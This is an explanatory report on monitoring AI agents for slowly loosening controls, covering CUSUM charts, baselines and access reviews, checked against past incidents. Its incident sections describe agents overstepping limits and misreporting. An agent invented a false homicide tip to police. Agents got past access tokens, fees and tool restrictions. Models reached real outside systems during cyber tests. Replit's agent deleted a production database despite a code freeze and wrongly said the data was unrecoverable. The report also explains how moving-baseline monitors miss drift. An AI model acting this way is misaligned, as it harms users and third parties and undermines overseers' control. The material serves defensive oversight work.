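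A careful reviewer can also approve a harmful action because the prompt does not show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on auto-approve, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. If review times are normal and defects still get through, the company should improve the prompts before blaming the reviewers.

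When the manager at the wholesaler ended the check on supplier records in June, the only signal available was the run of 900 approvals. If the accounting system logs which invoices a user opens, those logs would have shown the clerk's habituation. Nobody had checked the approved changes for errors, so the case belonged in the "unknown" row. Before deciding, the manager could have asked a colleague to check 50 of the 900 changes against the suppliers' original letters.

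Many companies would first have to start collecting this information, as only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. A company should tell staff what it records and why, but it should not set targets for these measures, because a reviewer who needs more comments can easily write "looks good" on every request. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends showing reviewers their own approval trend next to data on later defects, rotating the work so that no one reviews too large a share, and having a second person check some of the requests in any long run of approvals.

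## Separating a slow trend from noise and growth

Exceptions, approvals and permission counts vary from week to week, even when nobody has loosened any controls. The owner needs a rule for deciding when a rise is more than ordinary variation. Most alerting tools come with one, but it suits sudden changes, such as a burst of errors after a faulty update, better than slow trends.

### Why ordinary alerts miss a slow rise

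Suppose a company's agents carry out 4,000 actions a week and managers grant 16 exceptions in an average week, a rate of 4.0 per 1,000 actions. The weekly rate has a standard deviation (a measure of its usual distance from the average) of 1.0, about what chance alone would produce with so few exceptions. Then the average rate begins rising by 0.15 a week, reaching 4.15 in week 1, 4.30 in week 2, and 11.8 after a year.

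A common kind of alert compares each week with a *moving baseline*, the average of the previous eight weeks, and fires if the difference exceeds three standard deviations, which is 3.0 here. Those eight weeks lie 4.5 weeks back on average, so with a rise of 0.15 per week and no noise, the difference settles at 4.5 × 0.15 = 0.675. It stays there however long the rise continues, because the baseline rises just as fast. With noise, an unusually high week would set off the alert about once in 70 weeks, and whoever investigated would probably take it for one bad week.

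*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulates an agent that gradually went from choosing safe tools 75% of the time to choosing them 15% of the time. The score from a detector with a moving baseline peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 while the shift continued. Anyone who looked only at the end would have thought the agent was settling down. A score measured against a frozen baseline kept rising, but it took about 200 steps of drift to reach its alert level. The agent broke no rules, because the simulation's rules allowed all six of its tools.

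Moving baselines are common in proposals for monitoring agents. *MI9* (2025), a framework for controlling agents as they run, uses a sliding window and adjusts its thresholds to past variation. Even a check meant for gradual change can have this weakness. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at a large US retailer that compares the last 7 days with the last 30. In the exceptions example, the gap between those two periods would settle at about 0.25. Such checks still catch faults that develop over days, so a company should keep them and add a frozen baseline for slower changes.

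### A frozen baseline and a running sum

With the baseline frozen at 4.0, the gap keeps growing. The three-deviation limit is then 7.0, which the rate reaches in week 20 and exceeds in week 21. This is late because the rule checks each week separately, so ten slightly high weeks in a row don't trigger it if none exceeds the limit.

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM chart, adds up those small excesses. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the version that detects a rise:

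S(n) = max(0, S(n − 1) + z(n) − k), with S(0) = 0

z(n) is how far week n is from the frozen baseline, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart signals when the sum S(n) exceeds a threshold, h. In the example, z(n) is the week's rate minus 4.0, k is 0.5 and h is 5.

| Week | Exceptions per 1,000 actions | z(n) − 0.5 | Running sum S(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.15 | −0.35 | 0 |
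| 2 | 4.30 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.45 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 4.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 5.05 | 0.55 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 5.20 | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 5.35 | 0.85 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 1.00 | 3.85 |
| 11 | 5.65 | 1.15 | 5.00 |
| 12 | 5.80 | 1.30 | 6.30 |

The sum equals the threshold in week 11 and exceeds it in week 12, nine weeks before the three-deviation limit signals. The allowance pulls the sum back toward zero in normal weeks. Because the sum cannot go below zero, a long quiet period does not offset a later rise. Bourazas recommends an allowance of half the shift one wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

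The owner can also use the chart to estimate when the change began, by taking the week after the sum was last zero. Here that is week 4, which is three weeks after the change actually began but close enough for the owner to know which part of the change record to read.

Leaving out the noise exaggerates the CUSUM chart's advantage, because random variation will often push a weekly figure past 7.0 before the trend alone would. If the weekly figures are independent and normally distributed, the three-deviation limit has an even chance of signaling by week 14, and the CUSUM chart has at least an even chance by week 11.

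The advantage also depends on the size of the change. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average time to a signal when the level jumps once and stays there. With weekly data, the figures are:

| Size of the jump, in standard deviations | Three-deviation limit | CUSUM chart (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 155 weeks | 38 weeks |
| 1 | 44 weeks | 10 weeks |
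| 2 | 6.3 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| 3 | 2.0 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

Since the simpler limit is slightly faster for big jumps, it makes sense to run both.

### What sensitivity costs

A lower threshold gives an earlier signal but more false alarms. Bourazas lists the thresholds that produce a given average interval between false alarms for a chart that detects only rises and has an allowance of 0.5.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Signal in the exceptions example |
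|---|---|---|
| 2.849 | 100 weeks | Week 9 |
| 3.502 | 200 weeks | Week 10 |
| 4.389 | 500 weeks | Week 11 |
| 5.071 | 1,000 weeks | Week 12 |

Using the lowest of these thresholds instead of the highest detects erosion three weeks sooner but produces ten times as many false alarms. With a threshold of exactly 5, false alarms are about 930 weeks, or 18 years, apart on average.

That false-alarm rate is for a single chart. A company that tracks six signals for each of 120 agents has 720 charts, which together produce about 40 false alarms a year at a threshold of 5, or about 370 at a threshold of 2.849. Anyone who has to investigate 370 false alarms a year will soon stop checking alarms carefully.

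According to an approximation in Bourazas, raising the threshold to about 7.3 would cut the total to four a year. In the exceptions example, this delays the signal by only one week, to week 13, because the sum grows faster as the rise continues. But the chart would take about 15 weeks instead of 10 to detect a single jump of one standard deviation.

False alarms are also more common when each check has little data. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors daily for 30 days on census data that had not changed. One detector, the population stability index, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than 2 days with 200. In the detailed results, the number of false alarms is the same with and without a standard correction for running many tests, which makes each test stricter, although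 Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduces false alarms.

An agent that carries out 400 actions a week averages 1.6 exceptions a week at the normal rate of 4 per 1,000 actions. The standard deviation of its weekly rate is about 3.2 per 1,000, so a rise of 0.15 a week takes until week 25 to trigger the chart. If ten such agents do the same work, one chart for all of them signals in week 12. A shared chart can miss a single drifting agent, so agents that can pay money or delete files should also have their own charts.

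For small numbers, Bourazas gives a version of the chart that uses raw counts. Each week it adds the number of exceptions and subtracts (b − a) / (ln b − ln a), where a is the normal weekly count and b is the count to detect. To detect a rise from 16 to 20 exceptions a week, the chart subtracts 17.9. This version needs its own threshold because the values in the table assume a normal distribution.

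The published intervals between false alarms also hold only if the owner knows the true baseline. In this example, a baseline averaged over eight weeks has a standard error of 0.35. If the true rate is that much higher than the estimate, the same approximation gives a false alarm about every 77 weeks instead of every 930. With 26 weeks of data, a true rate one standard error above the estimate gives a false alarm about every 200 weeks. But if the company waits half a year to freeze the baseline, it may already include some erosion. It is safer to freeze an early estimate, use a higher threshold at first, and check the change record for anything that loosened during the weeks the estimate covers.

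Another assumption is that one week's figure does not influence the next. A backlog violates this assumption, because a team that needs exceptions this week will probably need them next week too. In Bourazas's example, a moderate correlation (0.5) between successive values shortens the interval between false alarms from 200 weeks to 38. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports a worse case, in which CUSUM alarms on an agent's prediction errors had a false-positive rate above 95% because the normal level of noise kept changing. Before relying on a chart, the owner should run it on an earlier quiet period and count the alarms.

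### Averages that hide erosion

A chart of an average can hide a slow trend when the group being averaged is growing. Suppose a company has 30 agents with 10 permissions each in January. By July those agents have 14 each, and the company has added 90 new ones that start with 5. The average has fallen from 10 to 7.25, even though each of the original agents has gained 4 permissions.

| Agents | Average permissions in January | Average permissions in July |
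|---|---|---|
| The 30 old agents | 10 | 14 |
| The 90 new agents | – | 5 |
| All agents | 10 | 7.25 |

The company's average number of permissions per agent fell by more than a quarter, even though every old agent gained four permissions and no agent lost any. This would look like an improvement on a dashboard that shows only the average.

The owner should therefore compare agents of the same age, for example by plotting permissions against months since launch, with a separate line for each quarter's new agents. If all the lines rise, agents are gaining permissions as they age. If each line also starts higher than the one before, the company is giving new agents more permissions at launch. The starting level matters because administrators often create a new agent by copying an old one. A copy made in July would start with 14 permissions, and measuring it against a baseline frozen that day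 would show no growth.

Each type of task also needs its own comparison. Suppose agents that handle payments need 10 exceptions per 1,000 actions, agents that sort mail need 1, and both rates rise by 20%. If payments shrink from 50% to 20% of all actions, the overall rate falls from 5.5 to 3.4. Applying the new rates to January's mix of tasks gives 6.6, which shows the rise. *MI9* also compares an agent's behavior only with earlier behavior toward the same goal, so that a new assignment isn't mistaken for drift. This method works just as well with a frozen baseline.

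### New models, new tasks and new logs

Some changes make old and new figures impossible to compare directly. Upgrading the model, for example, can suddenly change rates that depend on the agent's behavior. It doesn't change the agent's permissions or the exceptions in force, so counts of those should keep their baselines.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, set up a monitor with CUSUM alarms on one small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B, and used it on another, Llama 3.1 8B. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy Llama runs and separated failing runs from healthy ones no better than chance. After recalibration on Llama, it ranked a failing run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time.

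*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found the opposite error, missed drift. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini caught only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on one new model and 1 of 18 on another. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, respectively, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues. Both papers tested a switch between model families, which may be a bigger change than an upgrade from the same vendor.

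If the owner sets a new baseline after a model upgrade by averaging the new model's first few weeks, that baseline will include any erosion that has already happened. Suppose the upgrade comes in week 8 of the exceptions example, when the rate has risen from 4.0 to 5.2, and the new model needs half as many actions for the same work. The rate doubles to 10.4, although managers grant no more exceptions than before. The owner should double the old baseline to 8.0 and its standard deviation to 2.0, so that the earlier rise stays visible.

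The owner can find the conversion factor by running both models on the same tasks before the vendor withdraws the old one. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends repeating each task while keeping the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory fixed, which shows how much an agent's behavior varies when nothing has changed.

A new task should get its own chart and baseline. If the invoice agent starts answering supplier complaints, a single rate for both jobs would hide a change in either. The permissions for the new job still count as additions to the agent's original baseline, because a forger who tricks the agent can use them regardless of why they were granted.

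Changes in logging are easy to mistake for progress. If a software update makes the log record opening, editing and closing a file as three actions instead of one, a rate of 4.0 exceptions per 1,000 actions could drop to as little as 1.3. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) notes that the event types in an agent's log change as the agent gains tools and roles, while older methods for detecting drift in business processes assume a largely fixed list. The owner should run both log formats for a few weeks, or recount some old sessions in the new format, and mark the date of the change on every chart. Having the agent repeat one harmless task each week also helps, because the number of log entries for that task should stay about the same.

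### Tests on real deployments

Few recent studies that apply change detection to agents used records from live systems, though some titles suggest otherwise. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) presents a drift detector for production agents but tests it on 100 hand-written prompts. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) measures how many seconds its monitor takes to detect an anomaly, and its real-world evaluation draws on published case summaries. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes continuously comparing live agents with a baseline but leaves this to future work. Fernandez also tested the frozen baseline in two 250-step runs, one in a workflow program and one on an agent with a scripted stand-in for the language model.

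Two projects came closer to everyday use. The retailer's monitor that Nesen and colleagues describe has run for more than six months and found two confirmed defects, but it rates the relevance of search results, recommendations and offers. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a four-month pilot in which 18 engineers tested three agent workflows before each release and labeled every result with the versions of the model, prompt and tools. The system flagged 23 apparent declines in quality, of which 8 were genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false alarms.

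Neither project tracked permissions, exceptions or approvals, so the case for using CUSUM charts on those measures rests on the charts' mathematics and long use in manufacturing. A company that adopts them will have to measure its own false alarm rate.

### Who may reset a baseline

After an alarm, the owner can reset the running sum or the baseline, with very different effects. If the company has closed the unneeded exceptions, the owner can restart the sum and leave the baseline at 4.0. The textbook chapter describes restarting the sum at half the threshold, here 2.5, in case the correction did not work. If the level is still one standard deviation too high, the chart signals after about 6 weeks instead of 10, but gives slightly more false alarms.

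Resetting the baseline means accepting the new level as normal. Suppose the owner in the exceptions example does this at every alarm. The chart signals in week 12, the owner moves the baseline from 4.0 to 5.8, and the sum starts again from zero. If the rise continues, the same thing happens in weeks 24, 36 and 48. Each reset raises the baseline by only 1.8, but by the last one the rate is 11.2, nearly three times the original. NASA's engineers came to accept more and more O-ring damage in much the same way.

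The owner should be able to propose a new baseline but not approve it, because the owner's department benefits from looser limits. At the wholesaler, the head of finance owns the invoice agent, so approval should come from someone outside finance who does not depend on the agent to clear a backlog. The baseline should be kept in the same protected store as the change record. *Recursive Governance* (2026) similarly proposes a tamper-evident log that people outside the business line can read independently. It also requires an agent to be validated again after a change to its prompt, as it would be after a change of model.

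An agent can keep running while people decide how to respond to an alarm. *Recursive Governance* suggests that a person review the alarm first, and that the company take the agent out of service only if the deviation is very large or persists.

The person who approves a baseline reset should enter it in the change record, along with the evidence that the new level is safe. A rewritten rule or a new way of counting may justify a reset, but months of high rates do not. Every later report should show the distance from both the original January baseline and the current one, so that whoever approves a fourth increase of 1.8 can see that it will bring the total to 7.2.

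## Testing the signals against past incidents

A chart can show that a company's limits are loosening, but not that looser limits lead to harm. Past incidents can help test that link, because if erosion often comes before an incident, records from the preceding months should show it.

### Reading an incident report backward

An incident report usually begins with the first mistake and ends with the damage. To test the signals, an investigator can start from the damage and ask:

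1. Which limit was missing?
2. When did the agent lose it?
3. Which record showed the loss at the time?
4. How long before the harm did the record show it?

For the wholesaler's forged letter, the answers are:

| | Check on new bank details | Approval of small payments |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in | June | April |
| Record that showed it | Approval settings in the accounting system | Payment rule in the accounting system |
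| Time before the harm in July | About one month | About three months |

Anyone who knows how an incident ended can find some limit that would have prevented it, so two rules restrict the answers to the first question. Only technical controls count as limits, because an agent can disregard a written instruction. If no control against the harmful action was in force, the missing limit is the one the organization added or tightened afterwards. The organization's diagnosis may be wrong, but this rule prevents the investigator from picking whichever limit fits the theory.

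Each case then falls into one of three groups.

| Group | What happened to the limit | Can signals of accumulation warn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loosened over time | The agent had the limit at first and lost it before the harm | Yes |
| Absent from the first day | The agent never had the limit | No, because nothing changed |
| Present but failed | The limit was in force, and the agent got past it | No, because the limit had not loosened |

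An approval step that has become a formality belongs in the first group, even though it still appears in the settings, because falling review times could have revealed the decline. The investigator should also count missing limits rather than harmful events, so one wrong network setting that leads to four break-ins counts as one case.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of action its models took on real websites: running commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and getting around limits in the agent's own tool for fetching web pages.

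The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account at length, explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

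On 18 July the agent reached a page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

The agent had never had a technical block on acting on live websites, so the case belongs in the second group. Afterwards, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. The gap was visible in the test's setup, which anyone could have read before the first run, but a monthly count of permissions or exceptions would not have changed.

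Instructing the model not to submit forms might not have been enough. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case from the same report, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, and by most accounts the police learned of it on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized the company for the delay. The police then found the tip in the website's records. A filter that Anthropic did not control had marked it as spam, so it was never forwarded to them and the harm was small.

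### Restrictions that the agents got around

In the other cases from the October report, limits were in force. A local government's property map required an access token, and a state agency charged a fee for querying its database. A university's server was supposed to let visitors use one scientific tool, not run commands. Anthropic's own web-fetching tool had limits too. The agents got past all of these, mostly because they could not finish a task otherwise, a behavior Anthropic calls "persistence".

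These limits belong in the third group. Nobody had loosened them, so a chart of exceptions would have shown nothing unusual. The closest warning sign would have been a record of agents hitting a restriction and then working around it, which measures their behavior rather than their permissions.

### Tests with an open internet connection

Anthropic also tests how well its models can attack computer systems, normally inside an isolated, simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during these tests. The same partner company had built all the tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to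 a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

The missing limit was the block on internet access. Each company evidently thought the other had dealt with it or did not need to. Since this misunderstanding left the connection open, the block was probably absent from the first day. Anyone reading the transcripts at the time could have seen that the connection was open, because they contained public internet addresses that a sealed environment would never have reached. Trying to open an ordinary website from inside the environment before the first test would have revealed the problem sooner.

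One of the four incidents, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. An earlier search had covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic had not identified all such tests, so the search missed the January transcripts. It found them while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

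Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. For anyone searching logs after an incident, a list of agents that should have had access is a poor guide to where to look, because the problem is often that the list is wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident with a different cause. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had enabled internet access deliberately, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people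 and organizations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

Here the test's configuration was correct and matched what the testers had chosen. On the available facts, this limit was also missing from the start. The case would move to the first group if earlier tests had run without internet access and the institute had gradually opened the connection. A standard practice can hide that kind of history because nobody files an exception for following it.

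### The Replit database deletion

Replit's agent builds software from a user's descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business site SaaStr, was using it to build an application when the agent deleted the production database, which stored the application's live data. According to SaaStr, this happened after nine days of work, and the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

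The agent had direct access to the production database while developing the application. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, this was because Replit then used a single database for previewing, testing and live use. Lemkin had called a code freeze, instructing the agent to change nothing, but no control enforced it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its system for restoring data, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad also promised a postmortem in the post that NDTV reproduced. Replit's current documentation describes the separation as normal, with the live version of an application using the production database once a user publishes it, while the editor keeps using the development one.

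The limit was absent from the first day, and the harm came nine days later. A company comparing monthly snapshots would not yet have made its first comparison, and a weekly chart would have had only one point.

A count of excess permissions on the first day would have caught the problem, even though the trend in that count was useless here. The agent already had the right to delete live data, which it did not need for building and previewing an application.

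A backup provided another safeguard. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. According to heise online, the application was a demonstration, although it contained real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

### Incidents without a history

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its coding agent did more than the user wanted. Its article on auto mode, a feature that replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, describes three of them. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In the third, it tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

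In the incident of the deleted branches, the missing limit was probably a requirement that a person approve before the agent deletes anything shared. At least three permission histories would fit the incident, and much depends on which one is correct.

| Possible history | Record that would show it | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier, the engineer had clicked "don't ask again" for a broad family of commands | The local settings file, with a date for each rule | Loosened over time |
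| The engineer had always worked in bypass mode, without prompts | The mode recorded at the start of each session | Absent from the first day |
| The prompt appeared, and a usually careful engineer misread it | The log of approvals, with review times | Present but failed |

Anthropic does not say which of these happened, if any. It notes that many users set up blanket permission rules for convenience. This makes the first history plausible, but Anthropic does not connect those rules to any of the three incidents. The company presumably has records that would show what happened. Another organization can avoid this problem by copying the agent's settings and the relevant part of the change record into the incident file on the day it discovers the harm, before anyone repairs anything.

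### How the cases sort

| Case | Limit | Record that could have shown the problem | Time from loss to harm | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip, 2026 | Block on acting on live websites | The test's setup | Missing since the test began | Absent from the first day |
| Paid or restricted data, 2026 | Tokens, fees and tool limits | Log of attempts to get past restrictions | No earlier loss | Present but failed |
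| Partner's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Block on internet access | Transcripts with public addresses | Probably missing since setup | Absent from the first day |
| AISI's cybersecurity test, 2026 | Block on internet access | The test's configuration | Missing since the test began | Absent from the first day |
| Replit, 2025 | Separate production database | The agent's database access | Nine days | Absent from the first day |
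| Anthropic's internal log | Probably a person's approval | Settings files and approval logs | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the six cases is known to involve limits that loosened over time. In four cases the limits were missing from the first day, in one they were present but failed, and one case can't be classified. As far as anyone can tell from these accounts, signals meant to detect gradual loosening would not have warned of any of them.

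Replit's agent would have shown no drift from a baseline frozen on day one, because that baseline would have included the right to delete live data. The owner should therefore compare a baseline with the agent's written purpose before freezing it, or the charts will show a dangerous situation as stable.

### Why the count is weak evidence

Finding no cases of erosion among the five sortable cases is only weak evidence that erosion is rare. Even if the five were a random sample of all agent incidents, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with erosion causing as many as 45% of all incidents.

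The sample is also far from random. Five of the six cases involve Anthropic's models, largely because Anthropic searched for incidents and published what it found, while companies that don't search have nothing to publish. Most of the cases also happened in tests, which usually start from a fresh setup and run for a short time. An invoice agent that has worked for the same department for a year has had far more opportunity to collect permissions than a test agent. Small losses in real use, such as a forged letter that costs a wholesaler a few thousand euros, seldom lead to a public report.

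The accounts companies do publish are also selective. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organizations and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Readers therefore cannot calculate how often such incidents happen. The review was also still under way and had yet to cover a larger pool of lower-risk transcripts and Anthropic's internal use of Claude.

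Hindsight affects both how people read old cases and how they fix the problems. The gap in the police-tip instructions is obvious to someone who knows about the tip, but the person who wrote the instructions had to think of every harmful thing an agent might do on a random web page. Anthropic reports that its new blocking tool stopped all the October cases in a test. That is a reasonable minimum, but the company knew about those cases when it built the tool, so the result is weak evidence that the tool would stop the next incident.

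The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group, which is also a problem in Vaughan's work on the shuttle disasters. Incident reports leave out the agents that lacked the same limit and caused no harm. If half of all agents have an overdue exception, finding one in half of all incidents is not evidence that overdue exceptions make incidents more likely.

Two of the sources include some of that missing group. All 43 of AISI's runs had internet access, and 34 of them passed without an unsanctioned action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports various misconfigurations of the company's sandboxes (sealed environments for running agents) that models had used, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. So a missing limit often does no visible harm. Leaving the limit out is still unsafe, since nine harmful runs in 43 is a terrible record, but nobody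 can predict from a missing limit alone which run will go wrong.

A company with enough agents can build its own comparison group. For each agent that had an incident, it picks four others of about the same age that do similar work, and retrieves all their snapshots from a month before the incident. Someone who doesn't know which agents had incidents then records the signals for each. Suppose 3 of 4 agents with incidents had an overdue exception. The signal has no value as a warning if 12 of the 16 comparison agents had one too, but it probably has some if only 3 did.

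### What a signal with many false alarms is good for

Incidents are rare, so even a good signal will mostly flag agents that never have one. Suppose a company runs 200 agents and 4 of them have an incident in a year. A signal flagged 3 of those 4 beforehand, along with about 39 (20%) of the other 196.

| | Had an incident | Had no incident | Total | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 39 | 42 | 7.1% |
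| Not flagged | 1 | 157 | 158 | 0.6% |
| All agents | 4 | 196 | 200 | 2.0% |

Of the 42 flagged agents, 3 (about 7%) had an incident. A rule that suspended every flagged agent would also stop the 39 harmless ones, and the departments that rely on them would soon demand an end to the rule.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the one missed incident. If the signal flagged all 4 agents that had incidents, the share of flagged agents that had incidents would rise only from 7% to 9%. If it still caught 3 but flagged 5% of the other agents instead of 20%, the share would rise to 23%. Combining signals can reduce false alarms, for example by flagging only agents that have both overdue exceptions and a growing number of excess permissions, but it may also miss more incidents.

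The example also favors the signal by assuming that it is relevant to most incidents. If only one of the four incidents had come from erosion and the other three from limits that never existed, a signal of accumulation could flag the first reliably but the others only by chance. It would then catch 1.6 of the 4 on average, and about 4% of flagged agents would have an incident. A company should sort its incidents into the three groups before deciding how much to spend on the charts.

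Four incidents are also too few to prove that a signal works. A useless signal that flags 20% of agents at random would catch at least 3 of the 4 about 3% of the time. But if somebody tries 20 useless, independent signals on the same incidents, the chance that at least one does this well is about 42%. The company should write down its chosen signal and threshold first, then judge them on the next year's incidents.

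Still, in the example the flagged agents are 11 times as likely to have an incident as the others, so the flags help reviewers decide where to look first. Reviewing the 42 flagged agents would cover 3 of the 4 that later have an incident, while reviewing 42 agents chosen at random would cover fewer than one on average.

The value of a review depends on its cost. Suppose reviewing an agent costs €300 in staff time and halves the number of incidents that follow.

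| Agents reviewed | Review pays for itself if an incident costs more than |
|---|---|
| Flagged | €8,400 |
| All | €30,000 |
| Not flagged | €94,800 |

An agent that can pay suppliers or delete customer records may justify a review even without a flag. Only such a review would have revealed the missing limits at Replit and in the cybersecurity tests. A flag may not be enough to justify reviewing an agent that sorts newsletters.

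A flag can also trigger steps that take almost no effort and are easy to undo. The owner can let an overdue exception lapse, put a broad permission behind an approval prompt for two weeks, or ask whoever requested it whether the job it was for still exists. If the agent turns out to need the permission, the owner can restore it with an expiry date.

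## How much excess access periodic reviews remove

Reviewing a flagged agent reduces risk only if the reviewer spots the permissions it no longer needs and someone removes them. The evidence on how often this happens comes from reviews of employees' accounts, which companies have done for decades.

### How an access review works

An *access review* is a periodic check in which a responsible person confirms or revokes each permission. It usually has five steps:

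1. The security team exports the permissions from each system and assigns every line to a reviewer, usually the account holder's manager or the person responsible for the application.
2. The reviewer marks each line "keep" or "remove" before a deadline.
3. The team reminds reviewers who have not answered, and decides what happens to lines that stay undecided.
4. An administrator or a program removes the rejected permissions.
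5. The team files the decisions for the auditors.

The North Carolina Office of the State Controller, for example, has the chief financial officer of each state entity review a report of everyone who uses its applications. The officer checks whether each person still works at the entity, then looks at their access rights.

At the wholesaler, the head of finance would review the invoice agent. A review at the end of June would list its right to delete files on the finance drive, but the owner would have to add the April and June changes by hand because they affected approval steps, not permissions.

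### How often the rules require one

Companies that handle payment cards must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Its text, as reproduced by Microsoft, sets different review intervals for people's accounts and for application and system accounts. The requirement for application and system accounts took effect on 31 March 2025, according to BDO's *PCI DSS V4.0 Targeted Risk Analysis*. Financial firms have their own rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act in the European Union and the *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* in New York State. The New York deadline for having periodic reviews in place was 1 May 2025, according to JD Supra. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes voluntary controls that many companies adopt.

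| Rule | Minimum for people's accounts | Minimum for accounts that programs use |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Every six months | An interval the company sets in its own risk analysis |
| EU rules for financial firms | Every year, or every six months for systems behind critical or important functions | The same for "generic" accounts |
| New York rules for financial firms | Every year | The review clause mentions only users |
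| CIS controls | Every quarter | Every quarter |

These review requirements differ in depth as well as frequency. The CIS control requires reviewers to check that each account is authorized, so an approved agent with far too many permissions could pass. PCI DSS also requires them to check whether the access still suits the program's function.

*PCI DSS 4.0.1 and identity security compliance*, by the security vendor Delinea, counts AI agents among application and system accounts. On that reading, PCI DSS sets no fixed review interval for an agent with its own account. If an agent signed in as a clerk instead, its access would be reviewed every six months, but as part of the clerk's, and her manager would judge its permissions by her job. Separate accounts are still better, but a company that creates them should set a review interval at the same time.

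### One company's quarterly review

Detailed figures from a real review are rare. *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) reprints a 2021 study of a European company with more than 15,000 employees. In one quarterly review, the company asked 855 reviewers to decide on 71,464 permissions held by 10,891 employees.

| Decision | Permissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
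| Remove | 887 | 1.2% |
| None | 3,461 | 4.8% |

Reviewers approved 93.9% of permissions, revoked 1.2%, and made no decision on the other 4.9%, for reasons such as illness or technical problems. Later work quotes only one of the first two figures, and readers who see only the 93.9% may wrongly conclude that reviewers revoked the rest.

Whether 1.2% is too low depends on how many of the permissions were excess. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten identity management specialists to estimate the share of permissions that are excess in medium-sized and large organizations. Their estimates averaged 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. If the company was typical, about 16,300 of its permissions were excess, and the reviewers removed at most 887 of them, or 5.4%. That percentage would be lower if people needed some of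 the 887 permissions.

The third step of a review can greatly affect how much access it removes. If 22.8% of the 3,461 undecided permissions were also excess, revoking them all by default would have removed about 790 more excess permissions, nearly doubling the number of excess permissions removed. It would also have removed about 2,670 permissions that people needed.

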